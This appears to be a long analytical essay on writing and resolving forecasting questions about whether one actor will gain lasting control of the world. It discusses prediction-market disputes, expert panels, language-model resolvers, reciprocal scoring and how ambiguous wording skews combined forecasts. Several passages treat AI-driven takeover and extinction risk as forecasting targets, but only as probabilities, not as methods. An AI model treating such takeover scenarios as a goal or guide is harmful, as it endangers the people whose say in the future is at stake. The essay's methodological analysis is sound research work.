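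The worst known case was a $7 million market in 2025 on whether Ukraine would agree to an American mineral deal. It resolved Yes even though Ukraine had not agreed. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* blames one large token holder. *Mantic Monday* blames a group of traders who had bet on Yes and pushed for a vote while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended No with two minutes left, too late to change the result, and Polymarket then switched its recommendation to Yes.

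Disputes are becoming more common. Outlook Money cites a Bloomberg count of 230 contracts that went through the process in April 2026, compared with 79 six months earlier. In June, a dispute held up a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and traders disagreed about whether it met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that nine token holders had half of the voting power. Voters would have even more room to disagree on a question about irreversible control of the world.

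### A standing panel

A panel of experts can resolve questions for which there are no statistics. *AI safety forecasting questions* proposes such a panel, which it calls a "resolution council". The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned this list of questions, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere published it on his website. Many of the questions ask for the council's best estimate of a quantity, such as the percentage of GDP that will go to salaries in 2050. Another asks how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models by 2040. According to the list, China probably won't publish the figure and the line between the state and private companies is blurred, so the council would have to make judgement calls.

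The proposal also notes that a council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters about some questions, such as how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover comes from the first AI model at least ten times the size of GPT-4. Using the council's answer to score the forecasters would then partly defeat the purpose. The same problem arises when the question is whether an actor's control is irreversible. A council is more useful when it can collect evidence that forecasters didn't have, for example by interviewing the engineers who operate a data centre.

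Panels cost more than data series. If nine members each spent two days a year on the draft question and earned $1,000 a day, 32 years of rulings would cost $576,000. But a large panel can correct individual mistakes. If each member has an 80% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time on a panel of three and 98% of the time on a panel of nine. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the members would read the same statistics and might share the same politics, so their errors would be correlated.

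### A language model

Language models can resolve questions far more cheaply than people. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested a system that writes questions and later resolves them. AI agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents checked the drafts for ambiguity and other faults, which left 1,499 questions, all about events in the last months of 2025.

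In January 2026, three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 also ruled on those. An experienced forecaster then checked 100 questions by hand and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, one Yes and one No, and the system should have voided the other two questions. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

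They also estimate that about 4% of the questions needed to be voided, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. One of the three in the sample relied on data the US government stopped collecting during a shutdown. The human check took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

The models had trouble when the answer depended on something not having happened. News outlets rarely report that an official list hasn't changed, and the agents couldn't reliably use databases that require filling in a form. Bosse and colleagues also found that Gemini tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. On its own, Gemini would not have voided any questions. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

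Even a low error rate matters when the event is unlikely. Suppose the true chance of an event is 3%, and the resolver gets 1% of cases wrong in each direction, which is close to the rate of wrong Yes and No answers in the sample. The chance of a Yes ruling is then 0.03 × 0.99 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 3.9%, and about a quarter of Yes rulings would be false. Questions about the world in 2049 may also be harder to resolve than questions about last month's news. For the draft question, it would make sense for a model to collect the evidence and a person to check it before any Yes ruling.

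### Scoring forecasters against one another

Waiting until 2059 for a score is discouraging, and some questions never get a definite answer. Intersubjective resolution avoids both problems by using what other people say as the answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a version called Reciprocal Scoring. The organiser randomly divides highly accurate forecasters into two separate teams and asks each to predict the other's median forecast. If one team predicts 6% and the other team's median is 4%, the first team is off by two percentage points. Everyone can have a score within days, even for an event decades away.

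The method works only if honest effort is the best strategy. If the teams can talk, they can agree on a number in advance. Even without talking, forecasters might all answer 50% to save effort, and then nobody could improve their score with a more thoughtful answer. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore want rules that make such strategies impractical or unattractive, so that careful, honest forecasting is the only stable outcome. They call intersubjective scores a "silver standard" and say that organisers should trust them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help predict objective results.

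One way to check this is to pair each long-range question with a reciprocal one, which asks two teams to predict each other's forecasts. Earlier research found that reciprocal and objective scores are highly correlated, at least in the short run, but this is weak evidence about forecasts for 2050. If both teams share a mistaken belief about AI, they can predict each other accurately and still both be wrong.

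### The dispute over the panel's AI scenarios

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) used another version, in which the panel's own future opinion decides the answer. In one question, it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average forecast for the rapid scenario was 23% of panelists. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

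In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them would agree either way, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%.

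A forecaster's estimate of the share of a panel that will choose "rapid" can be far from the chance she gives rapid progress. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it otherwise. If the penalty is the square of her error, her best answer is the average of these shares weighted by their chances, which is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. If the penalty is the size of the error, her best answer is 10%, because that is the more likely result. Another forecaster might think that 24% of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens, because some people always do. He would also answer 24%, even if he thought rapid progress was almost certain.

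One of the report's authors, who was not stating an official position of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that reasonable people will disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest, so a direct question would have no answer to score. Asking about the panel's opinion makes it possible to reward accuracy, and it relies on the idea that a group's combined judgement tends to be better than most individual ones. The author defended presenting the results as probabilities but agreed that the report should explain the method and say that the probabilities were only for each scenario being the "best matching" of the three.

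This defence is partly right, because the expected share of votes is itself a probability, the chance that a randomly chosen panelist will pick the scenario. But readers wanted the chance that AI progress would be rapid, and respondents may have answered that question instead. By December 2, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This fixed the description of the results but couldn't establish which question each respondent had answered. Asking for both numbers separately would have avoided the problem.

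### When the winner controls the resolver

Most forecasting questions are written on the assumption that the outcome won't affect the resolver, but this may be false for a question about control of the world. An actor with half of the world's output could buy most of the tokens used to vote on the resolution, or take over the platform. A government that had disarmed its rivals could stop publishing its military budget and tell them to stop publishing theirs. The language model that collects the evidence might run on the actor's own chips, and panel members might be afraid to vote Yes.

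People already worry about much milder conflicts of interest. The president's son, Donald Trump Jr., advises both Polymarket and Kalshi, and his venture capital firm has invested in Polymarket. Michigan Public (2026) quotes the management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, who thinks the family's ties could compromise the federal agency that regulates such markets. That agency has about an eighth as many staff as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of American financial markets. The family's ties show that a government can have connections to a company that rules on its conduct, though they are not evidence that anyone influenced the Venezuela ruling.

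The possibility that an actor will capture the resolver lowers honest forecasts. If a forecaster sees a 5% chance that an actor will take control, and thinks the actor would prevent an honest ruling in three out of five such cases, their honest forecast that the question will resolve yes is 2%.

- If the actor would force a ruling of No, the chance of a Yes ruling is 2%, and she should answer 2%.
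- If the question would be void, only two outcomes affect her score: a Yes ruling, with a chance of 2%, and a true No, with a chance of 95%. She should answer 2 / 97, or about 2.1%.
- If she is trading and the ruling would be Yes but her winnings would be worthless, she should also pay only about 2.1 cents for a share that pays $1.

In all three cases, the published number is less than half of her actual estimate. Resolving the question Yes whenever an actor silences the resolver would not help in practice, because nobody would be free to announce the result or pay the winners.

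Some precautions would still help against an actor that gains control gradually. A panel that rules every year puts early evidence on record while people can still speak freely. Members in different countries are harder to pressure at once. Reciprocal Scoring can also reward forecasters before any takeover, but it rewards them for predicting other forecasters' answers. Those forecasters may have lowered their answers because they feared that a captured panel would not rule Yes, so the organiser should tell all forecasters to estimate the chance of control, not the chance of a Yes ruling.

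### The resolver clause

For the draft question, a panel that starts from published data is probably the best choice, because the data limit how much the members have to judge and the members can correct the data. The added text reads:

> A panel of nine people decides which tests each actor passed in each calendar year, and publishes its decision, evidence and votes by the end of the following year. Deciding that an actor passed a test takes six votes. AI systems may collect evidence but not vote. No more than two members may be citizens of the same country, and none may have money at stake in the answer or work for an actor that might pass a test. The remaining members fill any vacancy. The panel starts from official national accounts for output, SIPRI's figures for military spending and Epoch AI's for computing power. It waits at least 90 days after publication before using them, and later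 revisions do not change a decision. If figures are missing, clearly wrong or under the actor's control, the panel makes its own estimates. Missing figures alone do not void the question, but it is void if the panel can no longer rule freely. The final ruling is due by December 31, 2059. Each year, forecasters also estimate the chance that an actor will pass the tests, whether or not anyone is free to say so. The organiser scores them on how well they predict a separate group's median estimate, and these scores do not affect the ruling.

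## How ambiguity distorts combined forecasts

The panel will decide what the draft question means only when it rules, so until then each forecaster has to guess its interpretation. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question ambiguous if it is unclear which states of the world would lead to which answer, or if there is room for competing interpretations. The original draft, "Will a single actor control at least half of the world before 2050?", allowed many interpretations. Some people would count an actor with half of the world's AI chips, and others would count only an actor that could overrule everyone else. If a platform combines their forecasts, the result may not be a good forecast under either interpretation.

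### One question with two readings

When a question has several possible readings, the chance of a Yes ruling is

P(Yes) = Σᵣ *w*ᵣ*p*ᵣ,

where *w*ᵣ is the chance that the resolver applies reading *r*, and *p*ᵣ is the chance of a Yes under that reading. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance is 40% under the loose reading (half of the chips) and 2% under the strict one (overruling everyone). A forecaster who thinks the resolver is equally likely to apply either reading should answer 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2%, or 21%.

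If all forecasters reason this way, they all answer 21%, and it doesn't matter how the platform combines their answers. That is a good forecast of the ruling, but readers can learn little from it about the world. Suppose any actor that could overrule everyone would also have half of the chips. Then 2 of the 21 percentage points come from futures in which somebody can overrule everyone, and the other 19 come from futures in which somebody has half of the chips but can't overrule everyone. Even after a Yes ruling, the chance that somebody could overrule everyone would be less than 10%.

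Many forecasters probably skip this calculation and adopt whichever reading seems natural, without noticing the other. If half of them answer 40% and half answer 2%, the combined forecast depends on the method. The mean is 21%. Another common method, the geometric mean of odds, multiplies the odds from all *n* forecasters together and takes the *n*th root. Here the odds are 40 to 60 and 2 to 98, which gives a probability of about 10%. The median is unstable, because with fifty people on each side any number from 2% to 40% is in the middle, and one more forecaster can move it to either end.

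| Share of forecasters using the strict reading | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.6% | 19.0% | 40% |
| 50% | 21% | 10.4% | Anywhere from 2% to 40% |
| 70% | 13.4% | 5.5% | 2% |

The forecasters in all three rows have identical beliefs about the future.

Forecasters can also agree on how to read a question and be wrong about how the resolver will read it. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market on Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter jet did not meet the criteria. Traders who had bet on No lost, and a statistical test of trading skill classified them as unskilled, although they had been responding to public information about an ambiguous rule. According to the paper, no known diagnostic separates uncertainty about the criteria from informed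 trading. Forecasters' track records on ambiguous questions therefore partly measure how well they guess the resolver's interpretation.

### When unclear cases are void

Voiding a question when the outcome is unclear can remove more Yes outcomes than No outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives Yes a 10% chance, but half of the futures in which the answer should be Yes are too unclear to resolve. Only the futures that resolve affect her score, as in the case of an actor that silences the resolver. Those futures include a 5% chance of a Yes and a 90% chance of a No, so she should answer 5 / 95, or about 5%, which is about half of her actual estimate.

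Voiding would cause no distortion if it removed the same share of Yes and No futures. If it removed half of the No futures and none of the Yes futures, the forecast would rise to 18%. For questions about control, the Yes futures are probably harder to judge. A judge can easily see that nobody dominates a world with twenty strong rivals, but would find it much harder to rule on an actor that has half of everything through contracts, allies and minority shareholdings.

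Some platforms can split the payout instead. Polymarket can settle a question at 50–50, which pays each side half of the full amount. If that happened in the unclear Yes futures, a Yes share would be worth 7.5 cents on average (5 cents from the clear cases and 2.5 from the unclear ones).

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, examined 802,863 resolved Polymarket markets and found that only 0.4% had ended in a 50–50 split, a void or some other unusual settlement. But about 43% of the markets in the sample were about whether a cryptocurrency would go up or down within 15 minutes, which is rarely open to interpretation. Even 0.4% can matter when the event is unlikely. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, and the market has a 0.4% chance of being voided, always in cases where the event happens, then the chance that the market resolves Yes is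 0.6%.

Leaving out ambiguous questions similarly biases the evidence on accuracy. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), which tests an AI agent's bets on Kalshi, excludes a market on AI rankings because plausible benchmarks can give different rankings on a given day. That is reasonable, but we can learn little about how well anyone forecasts unclear questions from results on clear ones.

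### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

A 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, may be a real case of one question with two readings. CFR emailed its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes around the world. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports on the 362 responses received between April 30 and June 16. Of the respondents, 237 addressed every section and 119 answered only the first two. Among those who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older, 28% worked in international relations or security, and 17% worked in AI or computer science. Brandt and Segal don't claim that the respondents represent the wider population.

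The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, began by asking how concentrated or diffused "frontier AI capabilities" would be by 2035. Respondents answered on a slider from 0 (two or three actors could build frontier systems) to 100 (dozens of actors could develop them independently). Of the respondents, 46% chose the concentrated half of the scale and 54% chose the diffused half. Their answers formed two clusters, one toward each end, and only 10% gave a score between 40 and 60. An average would therefore match almost nobody's view. If the clusters were centred on 20 and 80, for example, the mean would be about 52.

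The slider probably didn't cause people to choose answers near the ends. On a similar scale for AI governance, most answers formed one broad cluster, and more than 80% of respondents expected governance to be more fragmented than coherent.

Brandt and Segal suggest two explanations for the split. Respondents may disagree about whether scaling laws will hold, meaning whether AI will keep improving predictably as developers use more computing power. If it does, only the richest developers may be able to keep up. Or respondents may have understood "diffusion" differently.

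Suppose two experts both expect two American companies and one Chinese company to lead in 2035, with thirty other organisations a year behind. One answers 10 because only three companies are at the frontier, while the other answers 90 because they count thirty organisations with nearly the best AI as diffusion. The questionnaire described the frontier as "a moving target, not today's benchmark", but anyone who forgot this and pictured the models of 2026 would probably expect dozens of developers to have matched them by 2035.

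People could also interpret "actor" differently. If five American and four Chinese companies were evenly matched in 2035, someone counting countries would answer 0. Someone counting companies would have to guess where nine actors belong on the slider, because only its ends were labeled.

The slider data can't separate these explanations, because each person gave a single number and didn't say what they were counting. Disagreement about scaling could produce the same two clusters as strict and loose readings of the question. The breakdown by age doesn't separate them either. Of the respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those 65 and older, but younger experts might have different beliefs about AI or a different idea of what an actor is. CFR also asked how confident people were in their estimates, but a respondent can be very confident without realising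 that the question has another reading.

A later question could help a little. It asked respondents to choose the most likely frontier landscape in 2035 from a list that included a US–China duopoly far ahead of everyone else and "genuine multipolarity" with at least five actors at or near the frontier. Someone who put the slider at 90 and then chose the duopoly may have counted companies on the slider and countries in the list, or used a looser idea of the frontier on the slider. Comparing each person's two answers would show how common this combination was, but the results would still be hard to interpret because five actors is far fewer than dozens.

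The summary of the results adds further ambiguity. Brandt and Segal report that 46% foresee concentration, which they define as two to three actors, but that was the label for the end of the slider, and a respondent who answered 45 presumably expected more actors. They also reverse the scale in the breakdown by age, where scores above fifty mean concentration, although zero meant "highly concentrated" on the slider.

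### Experiments with wording

If organisers give different wordings to randomly chosen groups, the groups should have similar beliefs on average, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which AI Impacts did this. Half of the respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone by certain years. The other half gave the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reaching it. For AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the date with a 50% chance was 34 years away when respondents gave probabilities and 17 years away when they gave years.

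The choice of milestone made an even bigger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at all tasks by 2047, but did not reach 50% for all occupations until 2116. This is strange, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. The words "tasks" and "occupations" may not explain the whole difference, because only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs.

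The survey also used three versions of a question on whether AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version, and the share of people who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 41% to 51%. One version covered any such outcome caused by AI advances, and another covered only those caused by human inability to control AI. For the narrower version, 51% gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the broader one, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. With samples of 661 and 1,321 people, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people gave lower answers for the narrower event.

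Wording doesn't always matter. Grace and colleagues added an example about biased AI to their definition of AI safety research, but this didn't change people's views on how much society should prioritise such research.

Members of the public may be much easier to influence. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of almost a million when the question came with example odds of unlikely events. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader expected the effect to be smaller for experts and smaller still for superforecasters, but added that even a thousandfold drop would make a massive difference.

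These experiments show that similar groups can give very different forecasts. They don't show what each person thought the words meant. Some of the effects come from the answer format or from example numbers, which can change answers even when everyone understands the question the same way.

### False trends and comparisons

In the invented example, the mean falls from 21% to 13.4% if the share of strict readers rises from half to 70%. A chart of the combined forecast would look as if people had become less worried about concentrated power, though nobody's beliefs had changed. A forum post arguing for the strict reading or an influx of new forecasters could cause this shift. Such a shift may partly explain why Metaculus' singleton forecast fell from 50% to 33%.

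Official clarifications can also change the reading. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, found 1,549 clarifications by question creators in a set of 185,550 Polymarket questions, so at most about one question in 120 had any. For each question, Polymarket's software files a request for an answer, often long before anyone can know it. In about 83% of the matches between a clarification and a request, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. If a clarification in the example told traders to use the strict reading, the price could drop from 21% to 2% in minutes. Someone studying the price history later should check for clarifications before looking for news that explains the drop.

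Comparisons between questions have similar problems. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes two markets on the highest temperature in New York. Kalshi's uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses one at LaGuardia Airport, and these often record different temperatures. A trader could be right to expect Yes in one market and No in the other.

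Gebele and Matthes also matched markets with the same meaning, from more than 100,000 events on ten platforms. The matched markets' prices still differed by 2–4% on average. Gebele and Matthes attribute this to practical obstacles rather than disagreement, since a trader who buys on one site and sells on another has to tie up money on both until the question resolves. A gap of three points between two sites is therefore weak evidence that traders have different beliefs or read the question differently. The gap between Manifold's 64% for a singleton and Metaculus' 33% is far larger and more plausibly caused by differences in wording.

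The outcome and the deadline matter just as much in comparisons between groups of experts. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. People sceptical of AI risk gave a 30% chance of catastrophic outcomes over 1,000 years. Someone who saw only the 0.38% and the 30% might conclude that the sceptics were much more worried than the superforecasters.

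Extremizing, a method used in combining forecasts, can magnify the effect of a question's wording. An average of many forecasts is often too close to 50%, because each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and answers cautiously. Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the average away from 50%, for example by squaring the odds. Suppose everyone gives 80% under a loose reading of the question and 20% under a strict one. If one wording leads two-thirds of people to the loose reading and another leads two-thirds to the strict one, the mean forecasts are 60% and 40%. Squaring the odds changes these to 69% and 31%, widening the gap from 20 points to 38.

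Extremizing makes sense when people have different evidence about the same event, because the group knows more than any one of them. If they have the same evidence but are answering different questions, there is nothing to correct, and extremizing can push the combined forecast outside the range of individual forecasts. In the original example, half of the forecasters answered 40% and half answered 2%, and the geometric mean of odds was 10.4%. Extremizing by squaring those odds gives 1.3%, which is lower than anyone's forecast under either reading.

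### Checking how people read a question

The simplest remedy is to explain the question better. Conrad and Schober (2000) tested how much this helps in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*. Professional interviewers asked 227 Americans the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. In the first round, interviewers read out the questions and left respondents to interpret them. In the second, about half of the respondents were interviewed the same way, while the others had interviewers who could explain what the questions meant.

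People who got explanations changed 21.8% of their answers, compared with 11.0% for the others. When respondents listed the purchases behind their answers, 57% of the items in the first interviews fitted the official definitions. In the second round, the share was still 57% for people who got no explanations but rose to 95% for those who did. One respondent had counted a sister who was away at college as living in the home, and left her out after hearing the official rule.

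In a sample of the recordings, respondents asked for an explanation on only 4% of the questions, while interviewers gave one on 87%, nearly always without being asked. People rarely seem to notice that they are using a different definition, so a forecasting site can't rely on them to ask in the comments. Rewriting the question may not be enough either, because respondents misunderstood 15 of the 17 parts of the definition of home repairs, which left no single phrase to fix.

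Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, add that the benefits don't depend on the interviewer. But in an earlier laboratory experiment by Conrad and Schober, explanations made interviews more than three times as long.

Clarification can also fail. *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* reports on 131 interviews about smoking, in which researchers probed what people took the words to mean and then asked the questions again with standard definitions. Given a definition, 12% of respondents changed their answer about whether they had smoked 100 cigarettes in their life. Other misunderstandings made no difference to people's answers. Some attempts to clarify during the interviews seemed to make understanding worse.

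These studies were about people's own homes and habits, so it is unclear how well their numbers apply to forecasts about 2050. But the smoking study's method would be easy to borrow. Before forecasting, people could decide whether a few short cases count as Yes. One case might be a government that forbids some uses of a company's chips, and another an alliance that could outvote one of its members. The organiser could then publish separate forecasts for those who counted each case as Yes and those who didn't, or explain which cases count and ask everyone again.

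Longer rules aren't necessarily clearer. On Polymarket, Mahrous and Di Pietro found that each additional grade level of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Markets with a clause about unusual cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute compared with markets without one, but among markets with such clauses, those that covered unusual cases more completely had fewer disputes. Mahrous and Di Pietro think creators add these clauses when they expect trouble, so the clauses probably don't cause the disputes. Still, the draft question has several hundred words of rules, and few forecasters will remember them all. A list of example cases with official rulings might help more than another paragraph of definitions.

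Publishing the full distribution of forecasts takes little effort and shows when nobody's forecast is near the average, as with the two clusters in the CFR survey. But it doesn't explain why the clusters exist. It can also miss ambiguity entirely, because if every forecaster weighs both readings and answers 21%, the distribution will show perfect agreement.

Randomly assigning respondents to different wordings can help show why their forecasts cluster. Suppose one group gets the original question, another gets the loose reading spelled out, and a third gets the strict one. If their means are 13.4%, 40% and 2%, the loose reading got about 30% of the weight in the original group's answers, because (13.4 − 2) / (40 − 2) = 0.3. CFR could also give some respondents a slider that counts companies within six months of the leader and others a slider that counts countries. If each version produced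 a single cluster, the original split probably came from the wording, but if both still produced two clusters, the split would look more like real disagreement.

The drawback is that it would take roughly 100 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in the mean from 21% to 13.4%, at the usual 5% significance level. CFR's survey was large enough for three versions, but the Metaculus questions on what AI companies will do with their power have attracted at most 70 forecasters. A market would also have to split its traders' money among the versions.

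### Whether narrow questions miss the point

Another option is to ask a separate question for each reading and publish the 40% and the 2% side by side. Forecasters could also estimate the chance that the resolver would apply each reading to the original question. Their answers would show whether they disagree about what will happen or about how the question will be resolved.

One objection to narrow questions is that they gain precision by leaving out what people care about. People are afraid of losing their say in the future, which could happen even if a dozen precise questions about AI chips, budgets and output all resolved No. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who proposed Reciprocal Scoring, acknowledge this trade-off between rigor and relevance.

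*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) argues that a question must be "settlement-legible" to become a prediction market contract, meaning that it fits a repeatable template, has clear evidence for settlement and closes at a knowable time. Football meets these conditions very well. From January 2022 to November 2025, platforms listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations, which attracted about $54.4 million in trading. Questions about control of the world don't easily meet any of these conditions. If forecasting sites posted only questions that are easy to settle, readers might assume that the questions listed are the ones that matter.

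Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend choosing narrow questions by what they reveal about the broad one. Ideally, the questions in a cluster should each correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with one another, so that each adds something. To test a question, forecasters estimate the chance of the long-run outcome *X* twice, once assuming that the answer to the narrow question *A* is Yes and once assuming that it is No. The Evidence Ratio is then

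|mean P(*X* given *A*) − mean P(*X* given not *A*)| / (ε + average standard deviation).

The standard deviations measure how much forecasters disagree under each assumption, and ε is a constant added to the denominator. Suppose *X* is lasting control of the world by one actor. On average, forecasters give it a 9% chance if one developer uses at least 30% of the world's AI computing power by 2030 and a 3% chance if none does, with standard deviations of 3 and 1 points. If ε is negligible, the ratio is 6 / 2, or 3. If they give *X* a 4.2% chance if Apple reaches $10 trillion and a 3.8% chance if it doesn't, with standard deviations of 2 points, the ratio is 0.2. The question about computing power is therefore much more useful, even though both are equally easy to resolve.

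This partly answers the objection, because it ties each narrow question to the broad concern with a number that readers can examine. But *X* is still ambiguous. If half of the forecasters think lasting control means half of the chips and half think it means overruling everyone, the standard deviations will be large, and even a good narrow question will get a low ratio. Forecasters still need to agree on what *X* means, though nobody has to be able to check it in 2050. A one-paragraph definition could be enough, along with a few example cases such as Apex's quiet influence over the AI council, which no published statistic would reveal.
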